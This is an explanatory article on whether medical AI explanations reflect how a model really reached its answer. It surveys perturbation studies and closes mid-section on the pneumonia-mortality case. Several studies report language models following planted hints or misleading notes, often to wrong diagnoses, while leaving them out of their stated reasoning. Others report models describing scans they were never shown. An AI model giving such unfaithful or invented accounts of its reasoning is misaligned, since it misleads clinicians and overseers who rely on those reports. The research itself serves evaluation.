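# Accuracy versus faithful explanation in medical AI

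## Accuracy, faithfulness and the kinds of medical explanation

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) covers computer systems that help diagnose disease, estimate a patient's risk or recommend treatment. Many of these systems are black boxes, meaning that people can see the data and the answer but not how the system got from one to the other. Developers therefore attach explanations to the answers, or use language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that write out reasons for their answers. Such an explanation can be false even when the answer is right, because it may list sound medical reasons for a diagnosis that the model reached some other way. When doctors, patients and regulators cannot fully have both correct answers and true accounts of how the system reached them, they have to decide how much each matters.

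Take an invented patient. A 61-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department short of breath, with a sharp pain in her chest whenever she inhales. She had a knee replaced nine days ago. Her heart is racing, her right calf is swollen, she has a slight fever, and her chest X-ray has a small shadow at the base of one lung. She has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has travelled to the lung. Her family doctor's referral letter ends with a guess at the diagnosis. The hospital gives the whole file to a language model and asks for a diagnosis with reasons. It might get any of these responses:

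| Response | Diagnosis | Stated reasons | What produced the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Embolism (right) | Recent surgery, swollen calf, racing heart | Those findings |
| B | Embolism (right) | Recent surgery, swollen calf, racing heart | The letter, which guessed embolism |
| C | Pneumonia (wrong) | Fever, shadow on the X-ray | Those findings |
| D | Pneumonia (wrong) | Fever, shadow on the X-ray | The letter, which guessed pneumonia |

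The doctor never sees the last column, so A and B read identically. In both cases the doctor can check the argument against the patient and find it good, and the woman gets the right treatment. But the doctor cannot learn from the argument how well the model will do with the next patient, whose letter may contain a wrong guess. In B the model has only added an argument for the family doctor's opinion, so a hospital that treats the output as a second opinion is counting the family doctor's opinion twice.

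C is wrong but still useful, because it shows the doctor that the model based its decision on the fever and the shadow, not the operation. The doctor knows that a clot can cause both a slight fever and a shadow, and overrules the model. The doctor also learns that the model gives recent surgery too little weight. The same objection applies to D, and the doctor may well overrule it too. But the developers will then be told that the model reads too much into X-ray shadows, and will look for the wrong fault. Responses like B and D are realistic. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) found that three commercial chatbots usually followed a hint planted in a medical exam question, often without mentioning it.

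### Accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility

Accuracy is how often a model's answers are correct, measured against a reference diagnosis or what later happened to the patient. Faithfulness is how closely a stated explanation reflects what led the model to its answer. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader, whether or not it is faithful.

People easily confuse plausible explanations with faithful ones, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out to separate the two. One of their examples is a system with an extra component that writes an explanation for each decision, trained on explanations that people supplied. The training makes the component sound more like a person explaining, but it doesn't guarantee that the text matches the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the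 worst kind when someone acts on it, as a judge might after mistaking the stated basis of a reoffending score for the real one.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that careful reading cannot show whether an explanation is faithful, because a reader who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by the system's users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, accept more of the right answers and do better at their task, although none of the highlights had anything to do with the program's decision.

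In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, make a similar distinction for medical images. They consider heat maps, which are overlays meant to mark the regions of an image that contributed to a model's output. They propose measuring a heat map's plausibility by how much it overlaps with the area an expert would mark. Fidelity, their word for faithfulness, is agreement with the mechanism the model used. A pneumonia heat map is plausible if it highlights the part of the lung where a radiologist would look, but it could still misrepresent a network that relied on a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray. Such a label is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but is not a medical reason for it.

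Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation approximates the model's process and so loses information, and for some inputs it will misdescribe that process. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and ask researchers to establish when a method is faithful enough to be useful, either for a particular model and task or for a range of inputs. On that view, a heat map could be faithful enough to use for one kind of scan but not for another.

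### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed definition in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They set four conditions that a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning text a language model writes before its final answer, must meet to count as a faithful explanation.

The first is causal relevance, meaning that each step in the model's reasoning has to affect its answer. If we replace "the right calf is swollen" with its negation and the model still answers "embolism" in the same way, that step didn't affect the answer.

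Causal dependence requires the conclusion to come from the stated reasoning. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a right triangle whose shorter sides measure 5 and 12 cm. A model calculates the third side as 13 cm and correctly gives the perimeter as 30 cm. If the question also includes a false statement that the three sides sum to 32, the model may answer 32 without mentioning that statement. Response B fails in the same way because its conclusion comes from the referral letter, which it doesn't mention.

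Completeness means that the text discloses every critical cause. If the swollen calf and the letter both pushed the model towards embolism and the text mentions only the calf, the explanation is incomplete even though every sentence in it is true. Barez and colleagues accept a simplified account of the causes, without every internal computation, as long as it leaves out nothing important.

Soundness, the last condition, concerns the quality of the reasoning, such as whether it follows logic or the standards of the field. Barez and colleagues say this is "not a strict requirement", because a model can reason incorrectly, and a faithful report of bad reasoning will contain bad reasoning. They are not entirely consistent, since they later call the conditions jointly necessary. But in their short summary, they require only that an explanation identify all the causally important factors and describe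 correctly how they relate. By that standard, response C can be faithful but unsound, and the doctor catches the error because the explanation shows the bad reasoning.

All of these conditions except soundness are claims about cause and effect, so checking them requires an experiment. In perturbation tests, researchers edit the question or the stated reasoning and check whether the answer changes as the explanation implies.

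### Justification and account of process

A doctor can be right to see a good argument for embolism in response B, because recent surgery, a swollen calf and a racing heart are reasons to suspect a clot, whatever produced the model's answer. Medical reasons that support an answer form a justification. An account of process describes what led the model to the answer, and it may be accurate even if it includes no good medical reason for that answer.

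Philosophers draw the same distinction about human action. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, a government taxes sugary drinks. A good reason for the tax is that it will help reduce child obesity, but the government's own reason may be that some of its members hold shares in a company selling low-sugar drinks. Learning about the shares does not make the tax a bad policy, but it changes what one expects from that government in future.

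In *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) apply the distinction to medicine and favour justification. Their imagined patient, Alice, has advanced cancer and wants to live to see her granddaughter born in six months. An algorithm designed to maximise quality-adjusted life-years (a measure combining length and quality of life) recommends palliative care. Telling Alice how the algorithm weighed its inputs would not tell her whether the recommendation suits her. She is better served by an argument that states its assumptions, for example that chemotherapy would add only six months and cause moderate discomfort. Alice can reply that six months is exactly what she wants. They argue that a valid chain of reasoning is enough for this purpose, and that "the algorithm need not actually have used that chain".

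They point to an existing program of this sort that identifies birds. One part classifies the photograph, and another writes reasons for the classification by matching a description of the species to a description of the image. There is no reason to think the classifier relied on the features the text mentions.

Muralidharan and colleagues' argument is limited for diagnosis because it assumes that the system may already be demonstrably reliable about the medical facts, and asks whether its recommendation fits the patient's values. For the woman with the clot, the facts are in doubt. A fluent language model can also justify a diagnosis of pneumonia, as in response D. A doctor can check that justification by comparing its facts with the chart and its medicine with the textbook, but can't check an account of the model's process this way, because the evidence for it lies inside the model. Barez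 and colleagues describe a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation helps a doctor verify the diagnosis, but it can also mask systematic errors that only an examination of the real computation would expose.

The opposite case, a true account without a justification, is decades old. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The program generated its explanations directly from its own code, so they matched what it did. It could report that it set a reduction factor to 0.75 when a patient's blood calcium exceeded 10, but not the reason, which is that high calcium makes the heart more sensitive to the drug. The programmers had needed that knowledge to write the program,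 but the program could run without it. In informal trials in 1979, a user asked why the program was temporarily reducing a dose, and Swartout had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

The distinction has since entered policy debate. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, a set of proposals drawing on Singapore's experience, suggests that evaluators could judge a tool by its justifiability when its inner logic is not transparent.

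### Where explanations come from

The digitalis program belongs to the oldest of three sources of explanation, the interpretable model, which is simple enough for people to see how it reaches each output. Examples include short decision trees and linear equations with one weight per variable. The Wells score for pulmonary embolism, which emergency doctors use on paper, is similar. It adds 3 points for signs of a clot in the leg, 1.5 for a heart rate above 100 and 1.5 for surgery in the past four weeks, along with a few other items, and anyone can retrace the total. According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, simplicity limits performance on scans, where complex patterns of shape and texture matter. Jacovi and Goldberg add that claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" need testing. Researchers once put attention mechanisms, the parts of a language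 network that weight some words above others, in that category, but later work cast doubt on whether those weights explain the output.

Post hoc tools explain a model's decision after it has been made, without changing the model. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes the main types. Heat maps, also called saliency maps, mark influential regions of an image. One variety, Ablation CAM, removes parts of the network in turn and records how much each contributed to the prediction. LIME, which works on any kind of model, fits a simple equation to the model's behaviour near a single case and uses the equation's weights as the explanation. SHAP divides the difference between a patient's prediction and the model's average prediction among the patient's features. A high heart rate, for example, might account for part of a raised risk.

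These tools approximate the model. Hatherley and colleagues defend them, but quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's objection that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model and make the original unnecessary. A heat map also doesn't show how the network used the region it marks, and it does little to justify the result. In *Data over dialogue*, Hatherley (2025) considers a system such as IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in images of the retina, and observes that highlighting even relevant features would give a doctor who disagrees little reason to accept the result.

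In medical imaging, researchers nonetheless show clinicians post hoc explanations more often than any other kind. Heat maps and similar overlays account for 37 studies (72.5%) in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*. Feature-by-feature displays have reached the market. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, authorized in April 2024 (FDA, 2024), estimates a patient's risk of having or developing sepsis, a severe response to infection, within 24 hours. MedTech Dive reported that it uses 22 parameters, including blood pressure and white blood cell count, and its display shows how each one contributed to the score (Klemovitch, 2024). SHAP is being studied for this kind of product. *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026) assessed how well 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians understood such scores.

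Language models write the third kind of explanation themselves, in ordinary prose. Most of the products that do this are general chatbots. Afolabi and colleagues tested versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and suggest that patients informally asking such systems for medical advice may be the most widespread use of language models in healthcare. Developers of specialised medical systems also rely on the reasoning text. Barez and colleagues sorted 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that 14 of the 35 medical papers had methods or safety claims that depended on treating the text as a real account of the model's computation. The medical sample is small, but its share, 40%, is nearly twice the share across all the papers.

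A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so the text, unlike a heat map, can be part of the computation that produces the answer. It can also be a rationalisation of an answer the model would have given anyway, and the order of the text does not show which it is. If a patient later asks the chatbot why it suggested pneumonia, the reply is a post hoc explanation.

### What people use explanations for

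Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024), in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, reviewed 44 ethics papers on AI systems that support medical decisions. Seventeen held that such systems must be explainable, and 27 rejected a general requirement. Part of the disagreement is about what an explanation is for, and explanations need different properties for different uses.

The most immediate use of an explanation is checking one case. The emergency doctor has a diagnosis and a patient waiting, and wants to know whether to order a scan for a clot or start antibiotics. Informing a patient is a separate task, because a patient like Alice can't assess a list of feature weights and wants to know whether the treatment serves what she cares about.

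A patient or clinician who thinks the system is wrong needs grounds to contest a decision, and an explanation of a single output may provide only some of them. The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, as summarised by Freyer and colleagues, argue that to challenge a result, people need enough information about the system's use of data, its potential biases, its performance and its role in the decision.

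Developers and hospital quality teams look for faults across many cases. They can store the explanation of every output and search for patterns. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* describes audits at several centres that used SHAP scores to reveal sex-specific biases in algorithms for sepsis triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. A doctor could not have seen these biases in the explanation for a single patient.

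Explanations also bear on who is responsible when a patient is harmed. Some of the papers in Freyer and colleagues' review argue that it is unfair to blame either the developer or the clinician for relying on a system whose workings neither could see. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) instead holds the treating clinician generally responsible, unless the technology had a fault that the clinician could not have foreseen or discovered. If the hospital accepted response D and sent the woman home with antibiotics, an inquiry would ask what the doctor could have noticed. The file would show a fever and a shadow on an X-ray, but not that the letter had determined the answer.

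## Testing whether a medical model's stated reasons are its real ones

An inquiry into response D could find out whether the referral letter determined the answer, provided the hospital still had access to the same model. It would run the simplest kind of perturbation test, submitting the woman's file again without the letter. If the model now answered "embolism", the letter had made the difference, and an explanation that left it out was incomplete.

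Researchers first record the model's answer to the original question and its stated reasons. They then change one thing, predict what should happen if those reasons are the real ones, run the model again and compare the result with the prediction. Making the prediction is the hard part, and most doubts about the results below concern it.

Researchers can test a model's explanation by editing either the case or the model's reasoning. They can delete a finding that the model cited, such as the swollen calf, and see whether the answer changes. They can reverse the finding, so that the calf is normal, and see whether the new explanation reflects this. They can add a misleading cue like the letter and see whether the explanation mentions it. They can also keep the case the same, rewrite the model's reasoning, and make the model answer from the rewritten version. A careful test also includes an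 edit that should change nothing, such as a rewording, because language models sometimes change their answers for no medical reason. Nearly all the tests use exam questions with fixed options, which lets a program compare the answers but leaves out the long, messy notes of a real hospital file.

### Deleting the findings a model cites

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six language models 150 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model had to name the key clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted each concept from the question in turn and asked again. Their Causal Faithfulness Score (CFS) is the share of cited concepts whose deletion changes the answer:

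CFS = |{c ∈ C : A(q without c) ≠ A(q)}| / |C|

Here q is the question, C is the set of cited concepts and A(q) is the model's answer to q. A score of 1 means every cited concept was necessary, and 0 means none was.

In their worked example, a newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother took lithium and has a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, was asked what further evaluation would most likely find. It chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, which fits a genetic disorder called DiGeorge syndrome, and cited five concepts: the facial malformations, the heart defect, the mother's substance use, DiGeorge syndrome and underactive parathyroid glands. The answer stayed the same when the researchers deleted either the facial malformations or the mother's substance use, but changed when they deleted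 any of the other three. The score is therefore 3/5, or 0.60, and Bolla and colleagues class the two concepts that made no difference as rationalisations.

Across all six models the average was 0.233, so fewer than one cited concept in four passed. Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test on stronger models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each of 100 MedQA questions, the model had to support every step of its reasoning with an exact quotation from the case. The researchers then blanked out one quoted phrase at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for 10% of GPT-5's steps, 12% of Claude's and 11% of Gemini's. The researchers describe this as removing reasoning steps, but they edited the question. A review of evaluation methods, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), calls the study the closest partial solution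 so far to testing clinical faithfulness, but notes that it is small and limited to multiple-choice questions.

A stated reason can contribute to a model's answer even if deleting it leaves the answer unchanged, so these figures don't show that nine in ten stated reasons played no part. In one of Afolabi and colleagues' examples, a six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair, and white blood cells containing large bubbles full of microbes. The diagnosis is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. The researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still reports that the boy has been in hospital several times with bacterial infections. Even without that sentence, the silver hair and the blood cells would point to the same disease. A doctor who had weighed all the findings would give the same answer after losing one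 of them. Exam cases often contain several clues to one diagnosis, so a model that understands the case well should score low on this test. Afolabi and colleagues accept that single deletions give only a lower bound on how much the steps matter, and suggest deleting several at once.

A changed answer is also hard to interpret. In the newborn's case, DiGeorge syndrome and underactive parathyroid glands are conclusions the model drew. Neither appears in the case description as printed, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted. When they only reworded the question, GPT-4o-mini changed its answer on one rewording out of three, so a change after a deletion might also have been caused by the different wording.

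Bolla and colleagues measured the effect of rewording for every model, which makes a rough comparison possible:

| Model | Cited concepts whose deletion changed the answer | Rewordings that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32 billion parameters) | 33% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% |
| MiniMax | 13% | 14% |

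For three of the six models, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as deleting a concept the model had called important. The comparison is imperfect because rewording affects the whole question, while deletion removes only a phrase. Deleting random phrases the model had not cited would be a better control. Still, for those three models, the score can't show whether an answer changed because the deleted finding mattered or because the answer was unstable.

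Inconsistent answering may also explain why the models scored as more faithful when they were wrong, with an average of 0.398 for incorrect answers and 0.212 for correct ones. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But they also asked every question ten times, and the less consistently a model answered, the higher its score (a rank correlation of -0.466). A model that gives two options similar probability will change its answer after almost any edit, and each change counts towards its score. If wrong answers tend to be less consistent, they will score higher even if their explanations are no more faithful.

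Afolabi and colleagues' data fit this reading. Removing reasoning turned about 31% of GPT-5's wrong answers right, but only 5% of its right answers wrong. Because GPT-5 had 92 right answers and only 8 wrong ones, the deletions still spoiled nearly twice as many answers as they corrected, and accuracy fell by two points. Afolabi and colleagues take the difference in rates as a sign that removing reasoning helped more often than it hurt, which doesn't account for the unequal group sizes.

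Bolla and colleagues also examined second opinions and found that two models picked the same answer 81% of the time on average, though their lists of cited concepts overlapped by only 8.8%. They interpreted this as agreement without shared reasoning. But when a single model answered the same question repeatedly, its own lists overlapped by only 3% to 14%. Because one model's lists vary this much, the low overlap between models can't show that they reached an answer through different reasoning.

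### Changing a finding and rereading the explanation

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, examined models' explanations as well as their answers. They tested 14 models with 30 kinds of edit and collected about 364,000 outputs, most of them on four sets of medical questions. Thirteen kinds of edit change the question, for example by swapping the patient's sex, making the patient a child or an elderly person, or replacing "reports" with "does not report" or "mild" with "severe".

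In one test question, the correct drug for preventing acute mountain sickness is acetazolamide. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, chose it, reasoning that the condition was acute mountain sickness and that acetazolamide treats and prevents it. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic", which is a different illness that develops over years at high altitude. The model's new reasoning began by equating mountain sickness with "acute mountain sickness (AMS)", and it chose acetazolamide again. The unchanged answer is weak evidence of a problem, because acetazolamide may still be the best of the four options. The new reasoning is stronger evidence, because it discusses an illness the question no longer mentions.

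Xu and colleagues count such cases with the Chain-Decoupling Rate, the share of edits after which the reasoning does not mention the new detail and the answer does not change. They could calculate it for 11 models, because for the three commercial ones they had saved only the answers. Over 10,615 changes to age, sex, severity or the presence of a finding, the outcomes were:

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
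|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | **72.9%** | 16.6% |

The 72.9% is the Chain-Decoupling Rate. A low rate is not necessarily good. Meditron-7B, a medical model, had the lowest rate, 25.6%, mainly because in over half of all cases it changed its answer without mentioning the edit.

The significance of the 72.9% figure depends on whether the edits should have changed the model's answers. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and for 98.5% of them, neither judged that the right answer had clearly changed. Keeping the same answer was therefore usually correct, and only the failure to mention the edit can count against the model. But a doctor choosing between drugs might also leave out a patient's age after noticing that it made no difference. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their count can't detect when a model takes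 the new detail into account but leaves it out of its stated reasoning because it is irrelevant.

The 98.5% figure is also weaker evidence than it appears. It includes questions that a clinician called ambiguous, and both clinicians explicitly judged the answer unchanged for only 60.4%. In about a quarter of the sample, the only edit was an added irrelevant sentence, which would not be expected to change the answer. The stricter clinician judged 27% of the edited questions invalid as written, so the models may sometimes have been ignoring edits that made no sense.

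Crude word matching does not explain the result. When Xu and colleagues had a second language model judge whether the reasoning used the new detail in any wording, the rate was 74.3%. The models' answers also depended at least partly on the case. The nine open models in the main comparison changed between 33% and 72% of their answers when the researchers deleted a whole sentence from the question, and between 17% and 72% when they added a useless one, such as a sentence about a cousin's recent trip abroad.

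### Rewriting the reasoning

The other 17 kinds of edit in Xu and colleagues' audit change the chain of thought itself. The researchers cut it short, deleted a step, swapped two steps or altered a number, and then had the model continue to an answer. If the model depended on its written reasoning, damaging that reasoning should cause more mistakes. The median change in accuracy across the 14 models was about zero, and for 11 of them accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. The researchers also had nine of the open models answer without writing any reasoning, and the typical model was no less accurate.

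Accuracy can hold steady even when individual answers change, because some become right while others become wrong. Mistral-7B changed 22% of its answers after the researchers deleted a step from its reasoning, and 23% after they replaced a few words with synonyms, so deleting a step had no more effect than a harmless edit. That supports Xu and colleagues' conclusion for this model, but accuracy may also have held steady because the model still had the original question and could solve the problem afresh. Many of the edits also gave the model no reason to answer differently, since deleting a step or altering a number rarely turns an argument for one drug into an argument for another.

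Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, edited the written reasoning of two small models that answer questions about medical images, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B. For example, if a model wrote that the heart appears enlarged and answered "yes" to a question about enlargement, they changed that one detail so that the reasoning implied "no", then checked whether the answer changed too. They either presented the edited text as evidence in a new prompt or placed it in the model's own output, as if the model had just written it, and let the model continue.

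LLaVA-Med followed the edit in 33.3% of cases when the text was presented as evidence and in 73.5% when it appeared in the model's own output. For MedGemma-4B, the figures were 55.9% and 61.6%. Rewordings that kept the medical facts changed at most 3.3% of answers, so random variation can't explain these results. With the second method, both models used their stated reasoning most of the time, which is nearly the opposite of what Xu and colleagues found. The two studies differ in their models and tasks, but also in what the edits mean, and a researcher can evidently make LLaVA-Med look mostly faithful or mostly unfaithful by choosing how to insert the text.

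Even the 73.5% figure is hard to interpret. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged 11 words, and a sentence stating that the heart is enlarged nearly answers the question of whether it is. The result also shows only that rewriting the reasoning can change the answer. The model may have based its original "yes" on the image, generated a sentence to match, and then changed its answer when the researchers supplied a contradictory sentence.

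The two models often failed to follow edits that switched left and right, a weakness that the average hides and that would matter in surgery. They followed these edits in only 17% and 47% of cases, compared with 86% and 74% when the edit changed whether a finding was present, though the left-right figures are based on just 29 and 38 questions.

### Hints and misleading notes

Planting a hint avoids the problem of redundant evidence. If a model answers correctly without the hint but switches to a wrong option when the hint endorses it, the hint is very likely the reason. Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to their 100 questions, naming a wrong option. A word-matching program then searched the explanations for any reference to the hint.

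| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

When the hint was wrong, Claude followed it about 80% of the time, whether or not its explanation mentioned the hint. When the hint was right, none of the models mentioned it in their explanations, but they would have answered most of those questions correctly without it.

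This is the strongest evidence of unfaithful explanation in the three audits, because the hint plainly changed the answers and two models' explanations never referred to it. It can still make the problem look worse than it is. The prompt asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning, and the program could miss an indirect reference to the hint. A model may also treat a flat statement that an option is correct as an instruction, and make the best case for that option. Omitting a hint is a fault only if the hint had an effect. GPT-5 did not follow about a quarter of the wrong hints, so its explanations in those cases did not need to mention them.

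Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) separate some of these possibilities in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*. They used 8,627 questions and two kinds of misleading note. One kind gives fabricated clinical evidence for a wrong option, and the other only asserts that the option is correct. They tested two open models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and one commercial model, GPT-5.4.

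The bare assertion misled the models more often than the fabricated evidence did. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option for 21% of questions after false evidence and for 49% after an assertion, and the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so for 63% and 73%. An assertion attributed to an authority raised GPT-5.4's choice of the wrong option by 71 points, while the same assertion attributed to the patient raised it by 4. A family doctor's guess in a referral letter is much like an assertion from an authority.

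For 1,153 of the questions, Linzmayer and Elhadad checked whether each model mentioned the note in its chain of thought and in the response a user would see. The two open models mentioned it in 81% to 98% of their chains of thought. All three models mentioned it in 7% to 90% of their visible responses, depending on the model and the note. The gap was widest for gpt-oss-120b, which mentioned the bare assertion in at least 94% of its chains of thought but only 7% of its responses. A test that checks only the response, as Afolabi and colleagues' did, would record the note as concealed, and it is concealed from a doctor who sees only the response. Someone overseeing the model could find it in the chain of thought if they had access, but OpenAI does not release GPT-5.4's full chain of thought.

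How often the model follows a note it doesn't mention also depends on the note. When GPT-5.4's response did not mention the bare assertion, the model had followed it 61% of the time, compared with 2% for the fabricated evidence. In the second case, the model had usually rejected the false claim and answered the question without discussing it, so counting every such response as unfaithful would be wrong about 98% of the time.

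Linzmayer and Elhadad then took 40 chains of thought in which the DeepSeek model had adopted the wrong answer without mentioning the note. They cut each one off at successive points, attached the opening part to a copy of the question without the note, and had the model finish it 30 times. Any pull towards the wrong answer therefore had to come through the written reasoning. When the note had contained fabricated evidence, the wrong answer typically reached a 50% chance about a third of the way through the text. When the note had only asserted the answer, the wrong answer reached 50% nearly three quarters of the way through. The study did not compare these results with ordinary reasoning, so the late rise may just reflect when models usually reach an answer.

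This reasoning helped produce the wrong answer but left out what had led to it. In Barez and colleagues' terms, it had causal relevance but lacked completeness. Xu and colleagues make a related distinction. They call a chain of thought "decorative" if it does not drive the answer, and unfaithful only if it also misdescribes what did. A doctor could receive reasoning with either fault, and a test for one can miss the other.

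GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, is the newest commercial model in these studies. Xu and colleagues tested the commercial models GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, and most of their open models have 7 to 14 billion parameters. The percentages are not reliable estimates for the stronger systems released since. Linzmayer and Elhadad's study provides mixed evidence about what to expect from those systems. GPT-5.4 was much harder to mislead than the small DeepSeek model, but its responses omitted the bare assertion more often, 87% of the time compared with 73%.

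### Medical images

A tester can directly check a model's explanation of a scan by taking the scan away. If the model writes that an X-ray shows a shadow at the base of the lung, its answer should depend on that X-ray.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) tested three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 400 questions, replacing each image with a random one from the same collection. In 38% to 43% of cases, the model described something in the original image but gave the same answer when shown the wrong one. They call this hallucinated visual reasoning. Some of these cases may not be hallucinated reasoning, because a random replacement can have the same correct answer. If the question is whether the liver is normal and both patients have normal livers, a model that looked carefully at each image would answer "yes" both times.

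*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use the X-ray when they answer yes-or-no questions about whether a finding is present. For each question, the researchers swapped in one X-ray with the same correct answer and one with the opposite answer. A model that reads the image should keep its answer after the first swap and change it after the second. Of five models that take both images and text, LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything, and Mistral-Small-4 changed about as many answers after one swap as after the other. The remaining three responded to the image, but they changed only 48% to 54% of their correct answers when the new X-ray had the opposite correct answer.

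Accuracy alone does not show whether a model used the image. On the full set of 2,548 questions, a medical language model that received no images scored 55.3%, higher than two of the models that received them. On one part of the set, where every finding asked about was present, it scored 91.8%, and a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Confidence is not a reliable sign of image use either. In *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026), models remained about 79% confident on average with no image or a black one, and 90% confident with a random medical image.

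Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether models used the image but did not examine the reasons the models gave. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) examined both in leading commercial models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers asked questions about images without supplying them. On average, every model described details of the missing image, without expressing doubt, more than 60% of the time. When Gemini 3 Pro was asked to diagnose from missing scans, electrocardiograms and skin photographs, its diagnoses were biased towards disease and often included urgent conditions such as heart attack or melanoma. On six standard sets of image questions, four models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without the images.

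They also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On unseen questions, it outscored the leading commercial models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described the X-rays, some of them indistinguishable from the reference explanations. A doctor therefore can't take confident visual detail, like the shadow in response D, as evidence that the model used the scan, though these results don't prove that a model invents its description when it has the image.

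### Readers' ratings

In the last part of Afolabi and colleagues' study, five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from the same three commercial models to 30 questions that patients had posted on a medical forum. On a five-point scale, the physicians gave GPT-5 4.03 for medical accuracy, Claude 3.65 and Gemini 3.49, and they judged GPT-5's answers the least likely to cause harm. The laypeople trusted all three about equally, at 3.98, 3.91 and 3.83. They found Gemini easiest to understand and GPT-5 hardest. Among GPT-5's answers, those the physicians considered more accurate tended to be harder for laypeople to follow.

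Lay trust clearly rose with physician-judged accuracy only for Gemini (a correlation of 0.47, against almost zero for the other two models). These correlations are uncertain because there were only 30 questions and the raters agreed only moderately. The physicians' scales cover logic, accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm, all of which a physician can judge from the text alone, yet the paper treats them as measures of faithfulness. The physicians rated all three models between 4.0 and 4.1 for logical consistency, including the two whose explanations had never mentioned a hint planted in the exam questions.

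## Does faithful explanation cost accuracy?

In the hint tests by Afolabi and colleagues, GPT-5 was slightly more accurate than Claude Opus 4.1, but only Claude ever mentioned the hints. This comparison can't show that openness reduces accuracy, because the two models differ in training data, size and much else. To test this, researchers have to take one model, make it more faithful, and measure its accuracy before and after.

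Few arguments about this trade-off rest on experiments that measure how much accuracy a given model loses when a developer trains it to explain itself truthfully. Many rest on comparisons between black boxes and simple models that people can read, and others on comparisons between language models of different ability. These comparisons are useful to a hospital choosing what to buy, but they don't show how that training affects a model's accuracy.

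### Readable models and black boxes

In the best-known medical case, US researchers in the 1990s tried several kinds of model for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues retold it in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The most accurate model was a neural network with an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each of the patient's features. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

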